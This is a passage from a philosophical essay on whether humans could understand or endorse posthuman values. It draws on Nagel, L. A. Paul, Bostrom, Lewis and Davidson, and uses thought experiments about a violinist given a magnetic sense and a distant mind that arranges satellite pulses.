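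If we enhanced ourselves enough to understand such minds, we might become someone else. Vinge compared the change to the development of a four-cell embryo into a child. Calling the embryo "enhanced" would be an odd way to describe so large a change, and saying that it had come to understand children would be odder still.

### What it does, what it wants and what it is like

"Understanding" a mind can mean knowing what it will do, what it values, or what its experience is like. People who say we could never understand posthumans often mean only that we could not know what their experience is like, which is probably the hardest of the three to know.

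The standard example is the bat. Many bats find moths by calling out and listening for the echo. Biologists can predict where a bat will fly and know that it wants the moth, but in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) Nagel argued that we cannot learn from this what the bat's experience is like. If you imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, you are imagining what it would be like for *you* to behave as a bat does. Nagel still believed that bats have experience. Intelligent bats might be equally unable to imagine our experience, and they would be wrong to infer that we had none.

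It is also possible to have one of the other kinds of knowledge without another. You may know that your neighbour leaves the house at ten past seven every morning but have no idea what he wants to achieve. A chess spectator knows that the grandmaster wants to win but not which move he will play. Anyone who has had toothache knows roughly what a stranger with toothache is feeling, but may not know anything else the stranger cares about.

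Even so, it can be hard to judge whether something is worth having without knowing what it is like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagined that you have one chance to become a vampire. You can't know what a vampire's life is like until you are living it, and becoming one will also change what you care about. So you can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each life and asking which you would prefer. Paul thought ordinary people face such choices too, for example when they decide whether to have a first child. She suggested they could choose on other grounds, such as whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

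In Paul's story, all your friends have already become vampires and tell you that it is wonderful. You might reasonably wonder whether vampires always say this. Suppose that some uploads acquire a new sense, and that you think there is an even chance that it reveals something worth having. If it does, 90% of them will praise it. If it doesn't, 80% will praise it anyway, because the operation makes people pleased with the result. After hearing one of them praise it, you should put the chance that it reveals something worth having at

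0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%,

so her praise has told you almost nothing. If only 10% would have praised a worthless sense, the figure would be 90%. It therefore matters a great deal whether an enhancement merely lets someone perceive more or also changes what she is inclined to approve of.

### Values we may already have

Bostrom suggested that some posthuman values might already be ours, even though we cannot yet imagine them. He relied on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and thought about them with complete clarity.

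Lewis's theory refers to wanting to *want* something because people can want things they wish they didn't. The cook craves crisps but would rather be rid of the craving, so on this theory she does not value crisps.

On Lewis's theory, a person can have values without knowing it. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry, because being soluble means only that it *would* dissolve in water. Similarly, the violinist has no magnetic sense, but she may now be disposed to want to want a certain kind of magnetic music if she could hear it. If she is, that music is already a value for her. Bostrom concluded that people could explore posthuman life without giving up their present values, since they might be finding out more fully what those values are.

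One objection is that the person who ends up hearing the magnetic music may not be a reliable guide to what the violinist valued. Marble disappears in strong acid, but this doesn't show that it was soluble in water. Similarly, a drastic enough operation could make anybody want anything. If the violinist comes out bored by the violin and devoted to magnetic music, she may have discovered something she valued all along, or the operation may have given her new values.

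Bostrom recognised that some changes might be too great for a person to survive. He compared this to an old doubt about whether the people who enter heaven are still the same people if their souls first lose much of their earthly nature. He thought that adding capacities threatened a person's identity less than taking them away, and noted that education can transform someone's mind without ending her life. This is reassuring about better memory or eyesight, but less so about a new passion, because adding one can also take something away if it leaves no room for the old ones.

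The violinist could try to find out which had happened. She could have the new sense for a year, then have the surgeon remove it and restore her brain to its old state, except for her memories of that year. If she still loved the violin and also wanted the new sense back, that would be fairly good evidence that magnetic music was a value for her. But without the sense she might be unable to remember the music properly, and have little more to go on than a note she had written saying it was marvellous.

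Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that people cannot assent to values that strike them as alien, and that something unknown cannot be a reason. He points out that someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it, such as enjoying flying and taking risks. He thinks we have no comparable reasons to choose a posthuman life, partly because it would result from countless choices by people with very different values.

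The claim that an unknown cannot be a reason is too strong. People read novels they know nothing about because a friend with good taste liked them. But Vaccari is right that there must be some connection with what a person already cares about, and the friend's good taste provides it. The violinist has such a connection to magnetic music because she loves music. She has much less reason to try an experience if all anyone can tell her about it is that those who have had it approve of it.

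Lewis's theory also does not guarantee that everyone would discover the same values, because it defines what is a value *for you*. The violinist and the bus driver might both become perfectly acquainted with magnetic music, and only one might want to want it. Greater intelligence alone may not bring minds into agreement either.

### A pattern nobody can perceive

A mind might control a million small satellites around a distant star, each sending out faint radio pulses. It might spend nearly all its time adjusting the satellites so that their pulses form a pattern that involves all of them at once and takes a century to unfold. Human astronomers could record the pulses but would see only noise.

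Astronomers could probably identify this value from the mind's behaviour. The mind puts a satellite back if a passing comet knocks it off course, and when fuel is short it goes without other things to keep the pulses right. Suppose they train a program to predict which of two arrangements the mind will choose, and it is right twenty times in a row. The chance of doing that by luck is about one in a million, so the program has captured something about what the mind prefers, even if nobody can say what it is.

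The pattern might still be only a means to something else, if the satellites form a kind of radar, for example. The astronomers could offer the mind a better radar and see whether it abandoned the pattern, much as one could offer the cook a pill to find out whether she cared about cooking itself. Davidson's requirement would be easy to meet here, since the mind is evidently right about comets, fuel and orbits. The astronomers would still not know what the pattern is like for the mind, if it is like anything, just as we do not know what it is like to be a bat.

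Whether a mind's values overlap with ours depends partly on how we describe them. If we say a mind values one exact relation among a million pulses, no human shares its value, but many do if we describe that same value as beauty. More general descriptions make overlap easier to find, and "it cares about something" would make every mind that values anything overlap with ours.

Even if the mind said in English that the pattern is beautiful, the word alone would prove little. Rubin (2009), a critic of transhumanism, warns that the meaning of familiar aims may change in ways we cannot necessarily understand now. Davidson made a similar point about scientists who reform their vocabulary: new words may express the old concepts, and keeping the old words doesn't show that people still mean the same by them.

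The way the mind treats the pattern is a better guide. A man deaf from birth, for example, might see his pianist wife return to the same pieces for years, try them in new ways, play them for friends and be bothered when they go badly. If he treats his favourite paintings in much the same way, he has good reason to think that she finds in music something like what he finds in painting. If the distant mind varied its pattern, showed it to other minds and sometimes went back to an old version, we would have similar grounds for calling its value a love of beauty. If it only made as many copies of one arrangement as it could, we would not have those grounds.

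Deciding whether to endorse the pattern would be hardest. The deaf man can approve of his wife's life at the piano partly because millions of other people, whose judgement he trusts on other matters, also love music, but nobody he trusts has perceived the pattern. Uploads might acquire the sense needed to perceive it and report back, but we would need to know that the operation had not simply made them easy to please. Until then, people could accept that the mind was doing no harm, but not yet that its life was well spent.

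They could *reject* what it did on much less evidence. Suppose the mind needed more metal and began to take apart an inhabited moon. The people living there could know what they were losing without perceiving the pattern. Someone might tell them that the pattern was worth more than their homes, and that they would agree if they could see it. They could not prove this false, but they would have no reason to believe it, and anyone who wanted their metal could say the same.
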